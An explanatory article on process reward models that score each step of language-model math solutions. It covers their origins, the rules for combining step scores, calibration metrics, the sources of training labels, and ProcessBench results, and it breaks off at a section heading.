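# Process reward models as verifiers of mathematical answers: accuracy, limits outside the training domain, and cost

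## What is a process reward model, and how does it score an answer?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a worked solution. Researchers developed PRMs for mathematics, where a language model can make a mistake in one step of a plausible solution and reach a wrong answer. The step scores indicate where a solution probably goes wrong. A formula can also combine them into a single number, which helps to judge a final answer, choose among several answers to the same problem, or decide how much to trust an answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists computer code, robotics and AI agents among the later applications, and covers the use of step scores both to select answers and as rewards in reinforcement learning.

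The generator is the language model that writes the solutions; many papers call it the policy. A solution is everything the generator writes in reply to a problem, including the reasoning and the final answer. A step is one piece of a solution, usually a line or a short paragraph. Mathematics has no rule for where one step ends and the next begins, so researchers usually have the generator put line breaks between steps and split the text there. A scorer is any model that assigns scores to solutions or steps.

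The main alternative to a PRM is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both. An ORM takes a problem q and a solution x and returns p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct. A PRM takes the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and returns p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_(t−1)], x_t), the probability that step t is correct, so a four-step solution gets four scores.

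Process reward models (PRMs) and outcome reward models (ORMs) differ more in their training labels than in how they are built. A PRM is trained with a separate target for each step. Many ORMs also produce a score after every step, or even after every token (the word fragments that language models process), but all those scores are trained on the same target, which is whether the final answer is right. Users normally keep only the last score.

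### From final answers to steps

The approach goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 paper from OpenAI by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each, and found that even the largest language models of the time did poorly on them. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to separate right solutions from wrong ones. To train it, they had the first model, the generator, write 100 solutions to each training problem, and they counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one. On each test problem the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the one with the highest verifier score became the answer. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion, roughly the same gain as from a 30-fold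 increase in size.

That verifier was an ORM, so its training labels marked a solution as correct whenever the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of candidates to 400, then fell. They attributed the fall to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

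A year later, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of label directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the same GSM8K problems. They asked human annotators to find the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. They then used the resulting PRM, and separately an ORM, to pick answers from 96 samples per problem. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM, compared with 22.3% for majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer and needs no scorer.

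Step labels brought almost no improvement on final answers. The PRM did slightly better on a stricter measure, the share of right answers that contained a reasoning error (3.5% against 4.4%), but the ranges that reflect disagreement between annotators overlap almost entirely. The near-tie is less surprising because the ORM had learned something like step checking. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. The two scorers were also not independent, because human labels were scarce and Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the ORM's parameters.

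Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied the same question at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems, and fine-tuned their large models from GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team chose most of these solutions because its current PRM rated them highly even though their final answers were wrong, which meant that each contained a step the PRM had misjudged. The ORM trained on a separate, larger set of 100 solutions per problem, whose final answers were checked automatically.

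For the test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each method chose one answer per problem. Lightman and colleagues reported that the PRM's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's for 72.4% and the majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased.

This result alone could not show that step labels made the difference, because the two training sets also differed in size and make-up. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people. They trained small scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels, and the scorers trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. The experiment also suggests why the DeepMind comparison was so close, since a small amount of step labelling worked about as well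 as a large amount of final-answer labelling. The case for step labels on competition mathematics is therefore fairly strong, although the controlled experiment used a PRM's labels rather than people's.

The 500 test problems later became a standard benchmark, MATH-500, and the best generators now solve nearly all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 99.4% on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*. The 2023 figures are still useful for comparing methods, but not for judging what current models can solve.

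### One scoring pass

Most PRMs score a solution in a single run, without writing any text. For example, Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on PRM800K and published the code for using it. In the sample problem, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn on Friday. On Saturday they take back a third of them, paint those white and return them. On Sunday they add another 18 pink ones. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white ones are then on the lawn. There are 12 pink flamingos after Saturday and 30 after Sunday, and 6 white ones, so the answer is 24.

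The solution in the example has four steps and goes wrong in the second, where it counts 18 pink flamingos after Saturday instead of 12. The error carries through, and the solution ends with 30. Scoring it works as follows:

1. Software splits the solution into steps. With this generator's output, the blank lines between paragraphs serve as the boundaries.
2. It inserts a marker after each step, a special token that ordinary text does not contain, and joins the problem and the marked solution into one text.
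3. The scorer processes the whole text once. At each marker it outputs two numbers, z₊ for "positive" and z₋ for "negative".
4. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the pair into a probability between 0 and 1: score = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)).

The four scores come out at 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94. The sharp drop falls on the step with the mistake.

The scores then rise again, although the solution remains wrong. Step 3 adds 18 to the wrong total of 18 and gets 36, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The PRM800K labels also stop at the first wrong step, so the scorer had no training examples of steps that build on an earlier mistake, which may explain why the scores rise. A high score late in a solution does not mean that every earlier step was right.

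Process reward models differ in how they produce a score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took models already fine-tuned for mathematics and replaced the final component, which normally predicts the next token, with two small layers that output a score. Lightman and colleagues kept that component and trained the model to predict a label as the next token after each step. Both designs need only one pass over the solution.

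Generative PRMs write their verdicts as text, and some write a critique of each step before the verdict on it. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained both types from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One lists "correct" or "incorrect" for every step and then gives an overall yes or no, while the other adds an explanation before each verdict. The critique gives a human reader something to check and lets the model do some calculation before it gives a verdict. However, the model must produce the text token by token, which takes far longer than one pass. A written verdict also doesn't include a numerical score. To get one, a user can take the probability that the model assigned to the word "correct", or run the model several times and count the verdicts. The section on finding the wrong step discusses how accurate these critiques are.

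### From step scores to a solution score

Ranking solutions by their step scores requires combining each solution's scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) formally describes a PRM as mapping a solution of k steps to k values between 0 and 1, which an aggregation rule then combines into a single score. Four rules are common, and they can rank the same solutions differently. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, so its third step looks doubtful, while solution B scores 0.85 on each of its four steps.

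| Rule | Calculation | Solution A | Solution B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiply all step scores | 0.34 | 0.52 | B |
| Minimum | Take the lowest step score | 0.40 | 0.85 | B |
| Mean | Average the step scores | 0.81 | 0.85 | B |
| Last step | Take the final step score | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |

The product has the clearest interpretation. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined their solution score. However, every additional step lowers the product. Twenty steps at 0.97 multiply to 0.54, while five steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.59, so the shorter solution scores higher even though each of its steps scores lower. This is partly justified, because a longer argument has more chances to go wrong, but it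 also penalizes a generator that writes out routine algebra instead of skipping it.

One remedy is the geometric mean, which takes the k-th root of the product of the k step scores and so removes the effect of length. In the example, it gives 0.97 and 0.90, which reverses the order. To test the effect on selection, *StrictPRMBench* (2026) deletes steps from solutions, rescores the edited versions and compares them with the other candidates. In all 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean.

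The minimum scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares it with the product, the maximum and the mean, and finds a slight advantage for the mean, but adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. The minimum has no built-in length penalty, but it ignores how many steps are doubtful, so a solution whose lowest step score is 0.5 gets the same score whether one step or six scored that low. In the 2023 OpenAI experiment, the choice between the product and the minimum hardly mattered. The product solved 78.2% of the problems and the minimum 77.6%. When the team counted neutral steps as negative, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%.

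The mean of the step scores is simple to compute, and Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024) used it in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* to rank the solutions that their models then learned from. However, many high scores can hide one low score. A solution with nineteen steps at 0.97 and one at 0.05 averages 0.92, which beats a solution with five steps at 0.90, even though the longer one almost certainly contains a mistake.

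The last-step rule ignores all the other scores, and in the flamingo example it fails badly. It gives the wrong solution 0.94, compared with 0.71 by the mean, 0.23 by the minimum and 0.15 by the product. However, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) reports that the last-step rule outperformed both the product and the minimum with its own PRM. This amounts to using the PRM as an ORM, but the PRM still beat an actual ORM, which suggests that training on steps improved the model's internal representation of a solution. Zhang and colleagues trace such disagreements to the training labels, which determine what a step score means.

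### Choosing among several answers

The simplest way to use one score per solution is Best-of-N, which samples N solutions and returns the answer of the highest-scoring one. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer among N sampled solutions. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct.

Suppose a generator attempts the flamingo problem eight times, and four attempts end in 30, three in 24 and one in 36. Majority voting returns the wrong answer, 30. Best-of-8 returns the correct answer, 24, if one of those three solutions scores highest. Under pass@8, the problem counts as solved because at least one attempt is correct. No method that picks from N samples can do better than pass@N, because it can only return an answer that the generator wrote.

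The gap between majority voting and pass@N is the most a scorer could add to majority voting. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2% and pass@8 averaged 74.7%, a gap of 8.5 points. On GSM8K alone the figures were 96.7% and 98.1%, a gap of only 1.4 points. A small gain over majority voting can therefore reflect either a weak scorer or a benchmark with little room for improvement.

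Weighted voting combines the two methods. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If the three solutions that end in 24 score 0.8 each and the four that end in 30 score 0.3 each, then 24 wins by 2.4 to 1.2. Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered the final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring solution, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit.

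### Ranking well and being calibrated

Best-of-N only needs a scorer to rank solutions correctly. Deciding whether to rely on a particular answer also requires that a score of 0.9 mean about nine in ten such answers are correct. Researchers use different measures for these two requirements. In a toy example that illustrates these measures, two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2.

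AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct item gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. The example contains four such pairs. The correct solution scores higher in three of them and lower in the fourth (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes how precision and recall change as a user lowers the score needed to accept a solution. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that are accepted. In the example, precision is 1 when the first correct solution is accepted and two thirds when the second is, and the usual way of computing the area averages these to 0.83. Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC has a chance level that varies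 with the share of positives and equals it, so a PR-AUC of 0.80 is excellent if 10% of the solutions are correct but no better than chance if 80% are. The same scorer also gets different values depending on whether "positive" means a correct solution or an error.

Expected calibration error measures how closely scores match the share of solutions that are correct. The researcher groups the solutions by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct solutions in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. If the groups are split at 0.5, the upper group has three solutions with an average score of 0.73, and two of them are correct, a gap of 0.07. The remaining solution has a score of 0.2 and is wrong, a gap of 0.20. The weighted average is 0.10. The result depends on how the researcher draws the groups, and it means little with so few solutions.

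The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the solution is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score for the four solutions is 0.175. Zero is perfect, and a scorer that always returned 0.5 would get 0.25. The Brier score is a useful summary because it reflects both ranking and calibration, but it doesn't show which of them is responsible for a poor result.

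Halving all four scores keeps their order, so Best-of-N makes the same choice and AUROC and PR-AUC don't change. But the calibration error doubles to 0.20 and the Brier score worsens to 0.23. Conversely, a scorer that returned 0.5 for each of the four solutions would have a calibration error of zero, since half of them are correct, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for choosing between them.

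A high AUROC does not guarantee good Best-of-N selection. Best-of-N compares only attempts at the same problem, but researchers often compute AUROC over solutions to many problems. A scorer that gave 0.9 to every solution of an easy problem and 0.2 to every solution of a hard one could have a high AUROC without distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts at either problem.

The best-known PRM, the large one from Lightman and colleagues, selected answers well even though its probabilities leaned slightly towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they compensated by counting a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%.

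## What do the training labels teach the score to mean?

A PRM learns to predict the labels on its training steps, so what a high score means depends on the criteria used to label those steps. Researchers get step labels mainly from human annotators, from continuations sampled after each step, or from another language model that judges each step. These sources can disagree about a step even when each works as intended, because they define a good step differently.

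### Human labels

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues told annotators to mark a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, such as those that were subtly misleading or valid but poor suggestions. A step's label therefore depends on more than whether the step is mathematically correct.

Annotators stopped at the first negative step partly to save money. An annotator who doesn't know the answer has to find the first mistake to judge a solution wrong, so marking its position adds little work. The 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems. A single generator wrote all the solutions, so the dataset may have few examples of some mistakes that other generators make.

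The earlier DeepMind study used a broader definition of an error. *AutoPRM* (2024), which adopted that definition, describes an error as a step whose reasoning is incorrect, or one that puts the correct solution out of reach unless the solver revises it. Monte Carlo labels rely only on a version of the second condition, which concerns what can still follow from the step.

### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human annotators with sampling. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct final answer, and estimated it as follows:

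1. Take the problem and the solution up to the current step.
2. Have a language model, the completer, write N continuations from that point, each ending in a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one and count the matches, c.
4. Turn the count into a label. The soft label is c/N. The hard label is "correct" if c is at least 1 and "incorrect" if c is 0.

The first step of the flamingo solution is correct. Suppose the completer continues from it 8 times and reaches 24 in 3 of them. The soft label is then 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is "correct". The soft label is low even though the step contains no mistake, because it measures how often this completer reaches the right answer from there. A stronger completer would give the same step a higher soft label. The estimate is also rough with only 8 samples. If the true success rate is 0.375, the standard error is about 0.17,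 so a second round of sampling could easily give 0.25 or 0.5.

Hard labels can mark wrong steps as good and sound steps as bad. The second step of the flamingo solution counts 18 pink flamingos instead of 12. If even one of the eight continuations corrects the count, or makes a second mistake that cancels the first, the wrong step gets a good label. A sound step in a difficult problem gets a bad label if all eight continuations fail for unrelated reasons.

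Both errors are common when the completer rarely succeeds. If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the answer, the chance that at least one of eight reaches it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A wrong step with that success rate would be labeled "correct" 57% of the time, and a sound step with the same rate would be labeled "incorrect" 43% of the time. Sampling more continuations reduces the second error but increases the first. With 16 continuations, the chance of a "correct" label rises to 81% for both steps.

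Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Accuracy fell as they sampled more continuations per step, which they attributed to false positives. Larger completers produced better labels, and one that had not seen the test questions in training produced clearly worse ones. The labels are probably less accurate on competition problems, since GSM8K is easy and completers often succeed on it.

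The method is appealing because it can produce large datasets without annotators. The Math-Shepherd dataset contains about 440,000 labelled solutions, compared with 75,000 in PRM800K. But the method needs problems with known answers and a great deal of computing, because labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating up to 80 continuations.

### Another model as judge

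A language model can also read a solution and label the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to check each paragraph in turn, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error. The model works without a known answer, and its labels, like most human labels, indicate whether the step itself is correct. However, if the model regularly misses a certain kind of mistake, steps containing it are labeled as correct in the training data.

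Formal proof checking can provide stricter labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs the steps of a written proof with lines in Lean, a language in which software can verify each inference. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, so a true statement without an adequate argument counts as an error. The checker is exact, but it checks the Lean version of the step. In one example, the true statement that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ received an "incorrect" label only because the Lean line named the relevant library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

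### Correctness and value

Human and judge labels mostly record whether a step is correct, whereas Monte Carlo labels estimate whether a particular generator will still reach the answer from that step. The second quantity is a value in the reinforcement learning sense, an estimate of future success from the current position. Zhang and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo training in effect builds a value model into the PRM. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature uses "PRM" for both kinds of model. Two PRMs can therefore give the same step different scores without either being wrong.

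The distinction also affects how to combine the scores. If the scores measure the correctness of single steps, multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, and taking the minimum identifies the most doubtful step.

A value is the probability of reaching the right answer given everything written so far, so the last value already takes the whole solution into account. Multiplying the values would count the same difficulty again at every step, and taking the minimum would often select an early step, when the problem still looked hard.

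Suppose one solution takes an unusual route and its steps have values of 0.375, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95, while another starts conventionally but ends doubtfully, with values of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60. The second solution scores higher if we multiply the values (0.44 to 0.13) or take the lowest (0.60 to 0.375). But the last value is the relevant estimate for a finished solution, and on that measure the first scores higher (0.95 to 0.60).

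Once a solution has stated its final answer, there is nothing left to continue, so the Monte Carlo label for the last step records only whether the answer is right. An ORM trains on the same label, which is why the last-step rule makes a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels act like an ORM.

Zhang and colleagues tested the aggregation rules on Best-of-8 and reported that, as expected, the last step worked best for Monte Carlo training, while the product and minimum worked better for human and judge labels. The differences were small. Their model trained on Math-Shepherd data averaged 65.4% with the last step, 64.9% with the minimum and 64.3% with the product. Their model trained on PRM800K averaged 64.7%, 65.6% and 64.9%, in the same order.

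There are good theoretical reasons to match the rule for combining step scores to the training labels, but the measured benefit is about one percentage point and does not always appear. The original Math-Shepherd scorer did slightly better with the minimum (64.5%) than with the last step (64.1%), and two other Monte Carlo scorers did best with the product. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM to judge step correctness, yet found the last step marginally better than the product.

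### Comparing the label sources

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of label sources by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on different data. They tested each PRM on Best-of-8 and on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or classify every step as correct. The F1 score in the table combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, averaged over four problem sets.

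| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (same Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Among the last three rows, human labels did best at finding errors and worst at choosing answers, and the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did the reverse. This fits the distinction between correctness and value, since Best-of-8 counts a right final answer however the solution reached it. But the three Best-of-8 results lie within one point of each other, and all fall below the 66.2% for majority voting. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. Best-of-N can overrate a scorer that misses flawed reasoning, as a later section explains.

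Only the judge row and the second Monte Carlo row use the same problems and solutions, so only that comparison isolates the effect of the labels. PRM800K also differs in its problems, the generator that wrote its solutions, and how the team selected them. The human labels still did best on ProcessBench, with less than a third as many examples. The judge-trained PRM scored far below the judge itself, which scored 61.2 when it checked the ProcessBench solutions directly. Much of the judge's ability evidently did not pass to the smaller model.

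Correctness labels outperform Monte Carlo labels mainly on harder problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo data scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on judge labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 with human labels and 36.1 with judge labels.

On OlympiadBench, another difficult set, the same Monte Carlo PRM accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained PRM. A scorer that had learned to treat difficulty as a sign of error would be expected to produce this result. However, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data failed in the opposite way, accepting 93.8% of the correct solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors.

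Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, on MATH, a scorer trained on their Monte Carlo labels outperformed one trained on PRM800K. They tested the scorers with Best-of-N, so the two studies do not conflict. They suggested that their scorer benefited from four times as much data and from training on solutions by generators like those in the test.

### Filtering the labels

Monte Carlo labels and judge labels contain different kinds of error, so agreement between them is a useful check. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. This procedure, which they call consensus filtering, kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on this subset clearly outperformed one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge labels. Filtering reduced the amount of training data needed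 but did not improve much on the judge alone. Best-of-8 results barely changed.

The team then compared hard and soft labels on a larger set of 3 million examples, which filtering reduced to 1.5 million. Before filtering, the two performed about equally, as they had for Wang and colleagues. After filtering, hard labels did substantially better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues say soft labels did worse because they give many correct steps a target below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart, and because eight continuations give only a coarse estimate of the success rate.

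They also varied the number of successful continuations that a step needed to count as correct. Results worsened as this number rose, so the best rule required only one success out of eight. That rule makes Monte Carlo labels depend less on how likely success is and more on whether it is still possible, which is closer to whether the step is correct. Wrong steps still count as correct if the completer repairs them, though the judge can catch some of those. A later section covers scorers that use the full Monte Carlo counts to predict a distribution.

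The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM using hard labels and consensus filtering. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on Best-of-8. It beat the PRM trained on human labels on both measures, and also beat majority voting. Automatic labels can thus outperform the available human ones, but this result required millions of examples, known answers and a 72-billion-parameter judge.

### Training with fewer labels

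Several newer methods reduce the need for sampling, known answers or human annotators. Their ProcessBench scores are not directly comparable across studies, because the base models and training solutions differ. Comparisons within each study are more informative.

The smallest change is to sample continuations only where an error seems likely. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, measure the generator's uncertainty at each step from the probabilities it gave its tokens. When a solution's final answer is wrong, they first sample continuations from the step where uncertainty rises most. They checked only 1.3 to 1.5 steps per sampled solution on average. On a set of 1,500 solutions, the method generated 40% fewer tokens than a binary search for the first error.

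A PRM trained on 40,000 of these examples scored 40.3 on ProcessBench, almost the same as the 40.7 from binary-search labels. The Qwen team's PRM, trained from the same base model on the much larger Math-Shepherd dataset, scored 28.9. However, Han and colleagues assume that every step is correct if the final answer is right, so a PRM trained on their data learns to accept flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

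Other methods use no step labels and learn only from whether the final answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method, PRIME, which derives step rewards from these outcome labels and updates the reward model on new solutions as the generator trains. It is difficult to tell from outcome labels which step caused a wrong answer.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. For each step t, its PRM estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by that point. The prediction for the whole solution is a weighted sum, P = Σ w_t p_t, where each weight w_t is proportional to exp(p_t/α), so the steps with the highest error estimates have the most influence. Training compares P with the outcome label.

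The smaller α is, the closer P is to the highest estimate. For estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, P is 0.54 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Taking the maximum would follow the principle exactly, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the PRM turned into an ORM because the last estimate alone was enough to predict the outcome, and the model output a trivial value everywhere else.

With the same base model and the same Math-Shepherd solutions, the weighted method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 with the original Monte Carlo labels. The researchers chose α using the benchmark's MATH problems, but the method also scored higher on the other three sets. It fell well short of the 56.5 reached with human labels. Part of the gap may come from the outcome labels, since a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning. In a separate experiment on PRM800K, the researchers replaced final-answer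 labels with labels derived from the human step annotations. The weighted method then nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label.

Judges can also label steps without known answers if they check each solution repeatedly. In ScalePRM, Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. For training, they kept one written check that matched the vote on every step. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on single checks scored 63.9. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with the vote on 89% of them and with single checks on 76%.

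Voting also slightly outperformed a judge that knew the right answer, whose labels led to a score of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biases the judge, which tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. This would again confuse the outcome with the correctness of the steps, which judge labels are supposed to avoid. But knowing the answer helped on balance, because single checks without it gave worse results.

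Gadetsky and colleagues use neither known answers nor written verdicts. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and use the probability a language model assigns to that sign. Suppose in the flamingo solution the model gives a plus after step 1 a probability of 0.95 and a minus after step 2 a probability of 0.60. The hypothesis that the first error is in step 2 then scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If the probabilities of a plus after steps 2, 3 and 4 are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80, the hypothesis of no error scores 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.21, so an error in step 2 is more plausible. The method uses logarithms, which turn these products into sums.

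The model scores several solutions together, so that the marked steps in earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. The PRM started from the same 14-billion-parameter model that supplied the probabilities, and trained on PRM800K solutions with the labels removed. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 when the original model scored each solution separately.

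On Best-of-8, it averaged 60.1%, while a PRM of the same design trained on the human labels averaged 60.0%. This near-tie is weak evidence about the value of human labels, because all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The ProcessBench gain is better evidence that a language model already holds usable information about step correctness. But the method has no outside check, so training can reinforce any mistake that the original model consistently treats as correct.

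## How well do step scores find the wrong step?

ProcessBench is the usual test of whether a PRM can locate a mistake. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built it at Alibaba (*ProcessBench*, 2024) because earlier tests used problems that had become easy or labelled only the final answers. People marked the first error in each of its 3,400 solutions or confirmed that there was none.

### How ProcessBench works

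The problems come from GSM8K (400 cases) and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. These models break lines in different places, so another model divided every solution into steps of a more even size. The team then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each collection.

Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise looked for the first step with a wrong calculation, an invalid inference, a misused concept or a missing condition. They ignored later steps because valid algebra on a wrong number is hard to call right or wrong. Three annotators checked each solution against a reference solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators didn't agree, so the benchmark leaves out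 many of the cases that divide experts. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, so some labels on the hardest problems are probably wrong.

A general language model can write the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. With a PRM, the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the first error. The four steps of the flamingo solution scored 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies the second step, but a threshold of 0.2 would flag no step. For PRMs that output a plain number, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and used it for the other three sets.

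The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2EC/(E + C). E is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model finds exactly where the first error occurs, and C is the percentage of sound solutions that it passes. The more common F1 uses precision and recall instead. On Omni-MATH, the largest Qwen PRM has an E of 64.8 and a C of 78.8, so its F1 is 2 × 64.8 × 78.8 / 143.6 = 71.1.

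F1 is a harmonic mean, so it penalizes lopsided results. A model that accepted every solution would have an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0. The Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly all sound solutions but located few errors, and its F1 on Omni-MATH was 7.7.

### The January 2025 baseline

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues released two PRMs that later studies still use for comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM with filtered labels from the previous section, scored 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 78.3. Most earlier open PRMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 27 and 42. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was prompted for the task and had no PRM training, had the highest score in the comparison, 87.9.

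The table splits the Omni-MATH results into their two parts and adds the average F1 over all four sets.

| Scorer | Errors located (Omni-MATH) | Sound solutions passed (Omni-MATH) | F1 (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 14.0% | 41.9% | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.2% | 83.0% | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.8% | 78.8% | 71.1 | 78.3 |
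| GPT-4o as judge | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as judge | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The older PRMs missed about six in seven errors on these problems. The larger Qwen PRM found more errors than the smaller one but also rejected more sound solutions. o1-mini did better at both. Every model in the table scored lower on Omni-MATH than on average, and a later section discusses how accuracy falls with difficulty.

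Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter ORM by having it score each solution one step at a time. It averaged 38.9, higher than several of the older PRMs but half the score of the PRM of the same size. Like the ORM in the DeepMind study, it had learned some step checking.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still lists the larger Qwen PRM first among PRMs trained on step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM again has the best overall result, although the paper's new method does 4.2% better on the MATH problems.

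### General reasoning models as judges

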